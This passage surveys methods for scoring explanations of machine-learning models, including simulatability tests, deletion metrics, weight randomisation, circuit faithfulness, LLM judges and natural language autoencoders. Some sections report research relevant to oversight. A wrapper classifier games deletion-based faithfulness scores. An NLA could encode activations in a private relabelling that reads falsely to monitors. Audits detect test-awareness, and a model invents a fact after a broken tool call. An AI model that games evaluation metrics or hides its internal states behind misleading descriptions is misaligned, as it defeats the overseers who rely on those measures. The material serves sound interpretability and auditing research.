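In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min) and got the range of its results wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names suggest a range, and Gemma relied on them even though they didn't match the arithmetic.

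The researchers turned such experiments into questions with known answers. A predictor read the conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it made it at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as making no change if the difference was at most 15 points. The investigating model had selected even the edits that made no difference as promising enough to test, so the predictor couldn't reject them for being implausible.

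Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, one small and one large, to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to five predictors ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped none of them. The researchers then trained the two models on the findings of earlier investigations, so that they would name specific causes and the edits that would reveal them. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. These explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strong predictors had already been doing well from the conversation alone.

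The same explanations can therefore have a positive gain with one predictor and a negative gain with another. A researcher who had used only a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked. That conclusion may be partly right, because a conversation often has several plausible causes, and a correct explanation of one won't help with an edit that concerns another. Still, a simulatability score means little unless the researcher reports which predictor was used.

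Karvonen and colleagues think their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different, which seems right. On medical records, a sensible reason for the answer is usually close to the real one. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so a sensible reason was much more likely to be wrong.

They ran the same test on three tools that read a model's internal activity, including SAE features with automatically written descriptions. Each tool had helped researchers discover behaviour deliberately trained into a model, but none helped the predictor here. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The tool that describes activity in ordinary sentences explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the relevant cases. Accurate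 descriptions of individual features may therefore do little to help predict what the whole model will do.

Direct training on the yes-or-no questions worked better. Both models learned to predict how edits would change their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. But when the researchers trained a different model on the same data about the small model, it predicted the small model's behaviour equally well. Unlike Mayne and colleagues, they found no sign that a model has special knowledge of itself.

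### Right predictions for other reasons

Like Hase and Bansal, Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test so that participants couldn't read the answer from them. Otherwise, a heat map might encode the classifier's output, for example by marking the left half of the picture for "wolf" and the right half for "husky". Anyone who worked out the code could predict every output without learning anything about how the classifier works.

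Even without a leak, the score depends on the model only through its outputs on the inputs in the test. If U is the predictor and x₁ to xₙ are the test inputs, then

score = S(U, e, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

This improves on a rating, which depends on only one of the model's outputs. But an explanation still gets the same score for any two models that agree on all n inputs, however differently they work. More varied inputs make such agreement less likely, but they can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output.

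This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what a model will do, but it matters to a researcher who wants to repair the model or predict its behavior on inputs unlike any in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that even its high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar text, because they only describe a correlation. In one of its examples, a neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The description "active on full stops" predicts the neuron's activity equally well in both cases, and a researcher can only find out which is true by changing that activity and seeing what the model writes next.

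## Scoring explanations by intervening on the input or the model

In an intervention, researchers change one thing and record what happens to the model's output. They can change the input words or pixels, the weights the model learned in training, or its internal activity while it runs. In each case the result comes from the model, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

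### Removing the highlighted words

If a model relied on the words that an explanation highlights, deleting them should make it less sure of its answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, based two scores on this idea. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words alone)

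A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because it needed little else.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model is 70% sure it is positive. Without the words that the explanation highlights, the model is 40% sure, so comprehensiveness is .70 − .40 = .30. If the highlighted words alone left it 65% sure, sufficiency would be .70 − .65 = .05.

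Both scores are necessary because a text can contain several pieces of evidence for the same label. Suppose a review contains "dull", "lifeless" and "boring", and an explanation highlights only "dull". That word alone may be enough for the model to predict a negative label, which gives the explanation a good sufficiency score. But deleting it changes the prediction little while the other two words remain, so the comprehensiveness score is poor.

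Hsia and colleagues calculated both scores for a classifier of long film reviews, highlighting the tenth of each review that a method ranked highest. (Attention here means the weights a model uses to combine information from different words.)

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | .38 | .01 |
| Integrated gradients | .26 | .08 |
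| Attention | .18 | .11 |
| Random words | .01 | .06 |

Deleting random words made almost no difference, as it should. But random words scored better on sufficiency than attention and integrated gradients did. The reviews are several hundred words long, so a random tenth still contains dozens of words, probably enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

### Texts unlike any in training

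Deleting a tenth of the words in a review produces text unlike the complete reviews a classifier was trained on, and keeping only a few dozen words makes it even more so. The classifier's confidence may drop because the text is unusual, even if the deleted words didn't matter.

Hsia and colleagues showed how far someone could exploit this. They trained a detector to distinguish whole reviews from cut ones and wrapped it around the classifier. Predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same. The wrapped classifier assigned zero confidence to the original answer when a review's highlighted words were removed, and full confidence when only those words were kept. The comprehensiveness of attention rose from .18 to .89. Even random highlights reached .65, well above LIME's score with the ordinary classifier.

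These scores are correct in a narrow sense, because the wrapped classifier does lose confidence when those words are missing. But people want to know how the classifier handles real reviews, and the wrapper didn't change that. An honest developer wouldn't build such a wrapper, but a team that selected models for high scores might get a milder version by accident.

One remedy is to train models on texts with words removed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds a copy of every training input with most of its words removed at random, and finds that models then handle such texts much better. This doesn't help with an existing model, because retraining changes it, and Hsia and colleagues object that the result is no longer the model people wanted to explain.

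Researchers can also choose the replacement for removed content more carefully. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read documents using their text, layout and appearance. It tried several replacements for each kind of input and measured how well the models still performed when random parts were missing. It then compared 13 explanation methods and found occlusion the most faithful overall. This is weaker evidence for occlusion than it appears, because occlusion and many of the metrics both work by removing parts of the input.

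### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map is supposed to describe what a network has learned. If researchers destroy what the network has learned and the map stays the same, the map can't have been describing it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the new maps with the originals.

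Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. This method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, but sets negative values to zero whenever the gradient passes back through a unit that transmits only positive signals. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

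In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label. A viewer could easily take such a map for a sensible explanation.

After several blocks of layers were randomised, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies gradients by the image. But the map differed from the original in which pixels counted for the label and which against. The correlation between the two rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This matters for crowd studies because a rater would have seen much the same bird in both maps.

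Passing the test proves little, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a failure may be caused by the images rather than the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it too. In that case, the saliency maps for the trained and random networks are similar and both correct.

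### Planting the answer

To test this objection, Yona and Greenfeld created tasks whose correct map they knew in advance. They placed two photographs side by side, one from a group that included espressos and bananas and one from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label was always the object from the first group. Given an espresso beside a baboon, a network that had learned the task should therefore use the espresso and ignore the baboon.

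Maps from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso, but with an untrained network they marked both photographs. In images of digits with an added rectangle or circle, Guided Backpropagation also correctly marked whichever the network had learned to identify, the digit or the shape.

So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the model, at least in these tasks. The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye. Adebayo and colleagues warn against this kind of inspection, although here the viewer knows what a correct map looks like. The two findings are compatible because many ordinary photographs show one central object, and a Guided Backpropagation map of such a photograph may reveal very little about the network, even if the method works when there are two objects to choose between.

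Researchers can also test explanation methods by planting a shortcut in the training data. They add a small mark to every training image of one class, train a classifier, and see which methods highlight the mark. The snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' images served the same purpose. Researchers have to confirm that the classifier uses the shortcut, because it could also have learned to recognise the animal. They can check this by removing the mark or the snow from some test images and seeing whether the classifier's answers change.

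The espresso task partly avoids the problem because the baboon carries no information about the label. However, the network was right on only about 77% of test pairs and may sometimes have relied on the wrong part of the image. In all such tests, the planted answer is simple and sits in one part of the image, so a method that finds it may still fail when a model combines many weak clues.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

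In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested what a neuron's activity does by copying it from one input to another. Suppose someone claims that a neuron represents years:

1. Give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activity. The model answers 2001.
2. Choose a second prompt, "The year after 2023 is", to which the model normally answers 2024.
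3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the neuron's activity with the value recorded from the first. Leave everything else to run as usual.
4. Look at the answer. If it is now 2001, the neuron carried the year that the model used. If it is still 2024, it didn't, at least for this task.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the answer to the first prompt. The model must do the task without mistakes, or a wrong answer could be due to its weakness at arithmetic.

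Huang and colleagues applied both this test and a simpler one to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. For the simpler test, which only observed the neurons, they took 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's prediction test. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each description, and searched a large collection of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fitted its description (precision), and 50% of the words that activated it fitted the description (recall). One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

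These descriptions were far better than random ones, which scored zero. But they still missed half of what activated the neurons, even though they were among the best GPT-4 had produced. Within this group, descriptions with higher prediction scores didn't do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). This is limited evidence against the prediction score, since all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

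The swapping test went worse, as Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as the description implied. They therefore swapped groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them.

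On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though those described as responding to numbers had more. Neurons chosen because their recorded activity matched the concept had a much larger effect than either group. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that matched best accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

Choosing the matching neurons worked, so the descriptions must have missed many of the neurons that mattered. If no choice of neurons had worked, the problem could have been the idea that neurons represent concepts at all. The matching neurons had an advantage, however, because the researchers selected them by their activity on the test inputs, while GPT-4 had written its descriptions from general text without knowing the tasks.

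### Changing one attribute of an image

Swapping activity tests whether a neuron affects the output. Researchers can also change a concept in the input and check whether the neuron or feature responds. This is easy with text but hard with photographs, which rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make such pairs. In one set, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while its species, pose and background stay the same. In the other, an object such as an umbrella disappears from a scene. The researchers checked the results with a classifier and by hand.

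They first matched SAE features to concepts using labelled photographs, allowing up to three features per concept. They then checked how those features responded to the edited images. Each pair counts +1 if a concept's features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing changes, and

score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Suppose an edit turns plain breasts into spotted ones in 100 pairs. The features for "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, an average change of +.55. The features for "plain" switch off in 40 and on in 10, an average of −.30. The score is .55 − (−.30) = .85.

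The score fell to almost zero for SAEs with random weights. Several established measures failed this check. One, which measures how well an SAE preserves the similarities between images, was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones.

Features that matched the labels on photographs well did not always respond correctly when the images were edited. For one common type of SAE trained on birds, the match kept improving as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature can match "spotted breast" in ordinary photographs because it responds to a species that usually has one, or to the woodland behind the bird. Changing only the breast makes this error visible, because the species and the woodland stay the same.

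Klotz and colleagues describe the result as causal alignment, but the test shows only that the attribute affects the feature. It doesn't show that the vision model uses the feature, because it doesn't change the feature's activity.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

Many researchers now try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce that behaviour on its own. The behaviour might be completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To score a circuit, they run the model on a prompt but replace the signals on all connections outside the circuit, usually with signals from another prompt, average signals or zeros. If the output stays close to the whole model's, they call the circuit faithful.

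Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this score picks the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size, because a larger one could do better simply by including more of the model. For each circuit they calculated

F = closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the whole model's, on 100 prompts

Q = share of answers that match the whole model's, on 100 other prompts

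On the year-comparison task, Q was instead the share of correct answers. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

The researchers first took circuits that earlier studies had identified, or that were built into artificial models, and replaced some of the parts with others. Misranking occurred in all 14 tasks, so it can't be due only to a poor search for circuits. They then applied four automatic search methods. These are the results for circuits found in ordinary language models, with signals from other prompts as the replacement:

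| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q from choosing the circuit with the higher F |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

A coin toss would misrank about half of the pairs, so the score is informative. The losses are also small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so some of these misrankings may be little more than noise. With all four methods combined, the misranking rate rose from 18.0% when the replacements were signals from other prompts to 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. Among the misranked Edge-SP circuits, choosing by the score with zeros led to an average loss of almost 12 points.

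Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals. The parts inside a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the network, but the test replaces that input with unfamiliar signals, much as deleting words gives a classifier unfamiliar text. One circuit may rank above another because it tolerates these signals better. To check this, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals whose restoration reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts.

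This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so some reversals may have been easy to find. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it reverses any ranking. The problem also affects Q, their standard of comparison, because Q comes from circuits running on signals from other prompts. The study shows that two reasonable tests of a circuit can disagree and that the choice of replacement can matter a great deal, but it is less clear that Q is always the more reliable measure.

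### Three measures and three different winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that measures can disagree even when every calculation is exact. Its example is a model with four features, a, b, c and d, that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

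Each of the three explanations compared gives every feature a number for its importance. The measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only an explanation's two highest-ranked features. A third measure, infidelity, treats the numbers as predictions of how far the model's score will fall when each feature is removed, and averages the squared errors.

| Explanation (importance of a, b, c, d) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
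|---|---|---|---|
| X (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Y (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Z (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of the explanations in opposite orders. X perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features, a and b, produce a score of only 1 without the others. Feature a matters a great deal, but mainly in combination with c and d. Heat maps give each part of an input its own number, which works best if the parts contribute independently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls this the linearity assumption and notes that other researchers have rightly questioned it.

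A constructed example shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen. Saifullah and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics on real document models, though they judged two others unreliable, including a version of infidelity. But the metrics don't always agree so well. Guided Backpropagation did well on faithfulness in Kares and colleagues' experiment but failed the randomisation test.

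Shanklin and colleagues think further research won't reveal which measure is correct, because highlighting a word doesn't have a definite meaning. It could mean that the word was necessary for the model's output, or that it was sufficient. Researchers have to decide which of these claims matters for the people who will use the explanation, and then choose a measure that tests it.

Their main example is the notice an American lender must send after refusing credit, which states the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names missed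 payments and recent applications.

Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. For example, if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. The Shapley calculation is accurate in the first case, but whether it is the right calculation to use depends on the purpose of the notice, which experiments on the model can't determine.

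### From a true explanation to one that people understand

An intervention can distinguish models that look identical to a rater. If one wolf classifier relies on the animal and another on the snow, a researcher can replace the snow with grass, keeping the picture natural-looking, and see which classifier changes its answer.

The researcher still doesn't know whether the explanation would teach anyone anything. The words that caused the mistake in Nguyen's newsgroup post meant little to the workers, and some of the sentences that Levy and colleagues found influential were filler.

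Descriptions in words can also be too vague to test easily. Over 30% of the neuron descriptions GPT-4 wrote contain the phrase "related to". One neuron supposedly responds to "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might include pasta, mozzarella, or both. Huang and colleagues had to decide which words fitted a description before they could test it, and they left out sentences where this was ambiguous. They suggest that a formal notation such as a programming language might work better, though most lay people couldn't read it.

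A description can therefore pass the test as the researcher interprets it and still mislead someone who interprets it differently. To find out what a description conveys, researchers have to give it to people and ask them which inputs will activate the neuron.

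## Language models in place of human raters

Every crowd study assumes that people give the answers. This assumption is less safe now that some crowdworkers use language models for help. Many researchers have also stopped recruiting workers and instead ask a language model, called an LLM judge, for the ratings or predictions.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the best-known early estimate of how many crowdworkers use language models. The researchers had Mechanical Turk workers summarise abstracts of medical papers, then examined the workers' keystrokes and ran a classifier for machine-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use a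 model and made using one harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste.

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed participants on a popular research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Others may have used one without admitting it. Detection is also getting harder. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing one is no longer good evidence that a person is answering.

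These figures come from writing tasks and surveys, and they probably overstate the problem for tasks such as clicking on pictures of ground beetles, where asking a model takes longer than answering. Workers are more likely to ask a model when they have to write an explanation or describe a feature.

Workers who consult the same model will also make the same mistakes. In the earlier calculation for a rare concept, three "yes" answers raised its probability from 1% to 75%, assuming that workers err independently. If all three passed on one model's answer, with the same 13% error rate, the probability would be only 6%, even though agreement between raters would look excellent. If a researcher used these workers to validate an LLM judge, the test would partly compare language models with each other.

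### A 97% match and a correlation of .74

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored SAE features with the detection test, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. The judge read a description of the feature based on 15 texts that activated it, then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it too. The feature's score was the share of correct predictions.

To validate the judge, three people did the same job for 30 features, and each made 450 predictions. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. But the correlation between each person's feature scores and GPT-5-mini's averaged only .74, ranging from .63 to .86 across the three people.

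These two figures are compatible because they compare different things. The match rate counts single predictions, many of which are easy. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the feature responds to words for round shapes. Nine of the 15 test texts have nothing to do with roundness, so any attentive reader would reject them. A text about the "eleventh round" of a sports event is much harder to judge.

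The correlation compares whole features, which nearly all score well. A single different prediction moves a feature's score by one fifteenth, and that is a lot when most features get 13, 14 or 15 right. Here is an invented set of 30 features that shows the effect:

| GPT-5-mini's score | Features | Person scores one higher | Same score | Person scores one lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
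| 14 of 15 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 13 of 15 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The person and the model disagree on 12 of 450 predictions, so they match on 97.3%. The correlation between their scores is .72.

The right figure depends on the use. The match rate is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-5-mini can make a single prediction much as a person would. A researcher who wants to know which features are more interpretable needs the correlation, and a correlation of .74 still allows the model's ranking to differ considerably from people's. Differences between methods can be even smaller than differences between features. Four of the five kinds of SAE that Jin and colleagues compared averaged between .912 and .924. They sensibly claim only that their new method does not make features harder to interpret.

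The three people also wrote their own descriptions before predicting. The study therefore compares people who both describe and predict against a pair of models that do the same. It doesn't test whether people would predict correctly from the model's descriptions, which anyone planning to read those descriptions needs to know.

Other validation designs are weaker. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the percentage of features that people and GPT-4o put into each of three categories. Those percentages could be identical even if the two disagreed about most features. The paper also compared the scores that people and GPT-4o gave, which is more informative.

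### What agreement with people validates

Jin and colleagues could check each prediction against the feature's recorded activity. Researchers have no such record for checking a language model's ratings of explanations, so they often treat human ratings as the correct answers.

Two SAE researchers rated the interpretations produced by the system in *From Input to Output*. The system also proposes how a feature's inputs and effects are connected. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the proposed connection from 1 to 5. A 3 meant that the connection was plausible but weakly grounded in the evidence, and a 4 meant that evidence from both the inputs and the effects clearly supported it. The model's ratings had rank correlations of .81 and .78 with those of the two researchers.

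The two researchers largely agreed on which interpretations were plausible enough to pass, and their weighted kappa on the full scale was .841. (Weighted kappa counts a one-point difference less than a four-point difference.) They agreed less, at .576, when they labelled the relation as the same concept at both ends, a shift from one concept to another, or no coherent link. One of the main findings is that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions at both ends did not have the same meaning at both. A language model assigned the labels behind that figure, and if two specialists often disagree about such labels, the figure is only approximate.

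This validation shows that the judge can replace the two researchers for the purpose of rating plausibility. Whether it can do more depends on how plausibility relates to faithfulness, which the comparison doesn't measure. Let a be the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, and b the correlation between people's ratings and faithfulness. The judge's correlation with faithfulness can then lie anywhere in the range

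a · b ± √(1 − a²) · √(1 − b²)

Suppose the judge's ratings correlate at .8 with people's ratings, about the value here, and people's ratings correlate at .3 with faithfulness. The judge's own correlation with faithfulness could then be anywhere from −.33 to .81. The judge could be much better than people at recognising faithful explanations, or it could tend to prefer unfaithful ones. To find out which, a researcher would have to give the judge explanations of known correctness, like the shifted heat maps that Baer and colleagues showed to people.

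Human agreement is a better check when the judge only has to decide what a text says. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a judge to decide whether descriptions of a model's internal state mentioned that the model was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. People can settle that question by reading the descriptions, but they can't tell from them whether the model really suspected a test.

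### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation, the list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer while it processes one token. It consists of two further language models, both adapted from the one under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it, z.
2. The reconstructor receives only the text z and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
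3. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that bring ĥ close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the text and always gives the mean scores 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three of the company's Claude models.

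The method is attractive because it doesn't need people to rate or label anything. Anthropic explains in its announcement that researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what an activation encodes, so they count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This replaces human taste with a measurement, but the measurement only compares the numbers in the original activation with those in the reconstruction and doesn't check the text against anything.

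Suppose the verbalizer writes "Rome" whenever the activation is about Paris and "Paris" whenever it is about Rome, and the reconstructor has learned the same swap. The reconstruction is as good as before, and every statement about either city is false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any consistent relabelling. If π is the rule that replaces each text with another, and the new reconstructor first undoes π, then

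reconstructor(π⁻¹(π(z))) = reconstructor(z)

No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that the words mean the same thing to a reader as to the reconstructor. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the related, non-mathematical argument that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" may lead you to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains only sparkling water.

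A complete private code seems unlikely in practice. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and they later penalised it for drifting far from that style. When they paraphrased its descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. However, Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two NLAs: its own reconstructor worked better on its texts than a reconstructor from another NLA family did.

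False details are a more ordinary problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA produced a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Such a claim can still help the reconstructor because the chronicle's name points to Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right theme worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA off with implausible claims. It reconstructed activations almost as well as the standard version, though a judge found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

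The descriptions do have some connection to what the model does. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, an NLA's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the next line with a word other than "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers.

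Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the text captures one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may work like a new instruction in the prompt. They accept that the state affects the choice but think the state could be a belief, a representation of the task or a leaning towards some output. Their objection seems right, since the intervention would have the same effect in each case.

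### More useful and less accurate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims help the reconstructor more. The descriptions also became more informative but worse written. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They found that as reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions, but the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects also rose.

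They could see this because they scored the three properties separately. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted as judge for all of them, but it saw different material each time:

| Property | What the judge sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The description and a question | Answers the question |
| Support | The description and the original text | Checks each claim against the text |
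| Writing | The description alone | Counts unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages |

A single overall rating would have mixed these up, and a description could have earned marks for accuracy just by being fluent. In one case, the original text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in a single sentence. The names failed on support because they were false, and on writing because they contradicted each other. But two of the surnames resemble "Grizzell", so they may well have helped the reconstructor.

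The information score includes a check that a description contains more than the general topic. Suppose the original text is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the question is who lent the book. The judge answers once from the description of this text and once from the description of a near twin, "Bob lent Alice a book". The score is

separation = log(probability of the right answer from the matching description / probability of the right answer from the twin's description)

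A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores about 0. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 with the matching description and 0.2 with the twin's, the separation is log 4, or 1.39. In the three models, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 before the main training to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps.

By the end, the judge found 78% to 84% of claims unsupported or contradicted. Some of the unsupported claims may still have been true, because an NLA is supposed to reveal things that aren't in the text, such as a rhyme the model is planning, and the judge would count a correct claim of that kind as unsupported. This may help explain why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no increase when they counted verifiably false claims, though they also used different models and a different judge.

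Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward, which depends on a single best guess at the activation. For example, if an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a text that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the best single guess is the average, which is zero with or without the text, so the text gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and rewards texts that help to remove it. If the noisy version lies between north and east, "east or west" shows that the original pointed east.

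| Model | Training | Correct answers about the original text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
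| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's claims are clearly better supported and its writing is clearly better, and it keeps almost as much information about the original text. But most claims still lack support, and the new reward doesn't compare the text with the facts either.

### Auditing tasks with known answers

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on questions an auditor might ask, in situations where the researchers knew the answer. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

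In one task, the researchers showed Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If Qwen's answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A judge then read the NLA's description and had to say whether the mark had influenced the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar task to ask whether the square marked correct answers, which is a fact about the prompt. In the new version, the judge has to identify a fact about the model that only an intervention can establish.

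Another task tested for knowledge that the model has but can't readily report, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. In a third task, a broken tool prevented Qwen from looking up a fact, and Qwen invented one. The judge checked whether the description revealed the invention with a phrase such as "mock license records". Results on this task varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use it to compare versions of the method.

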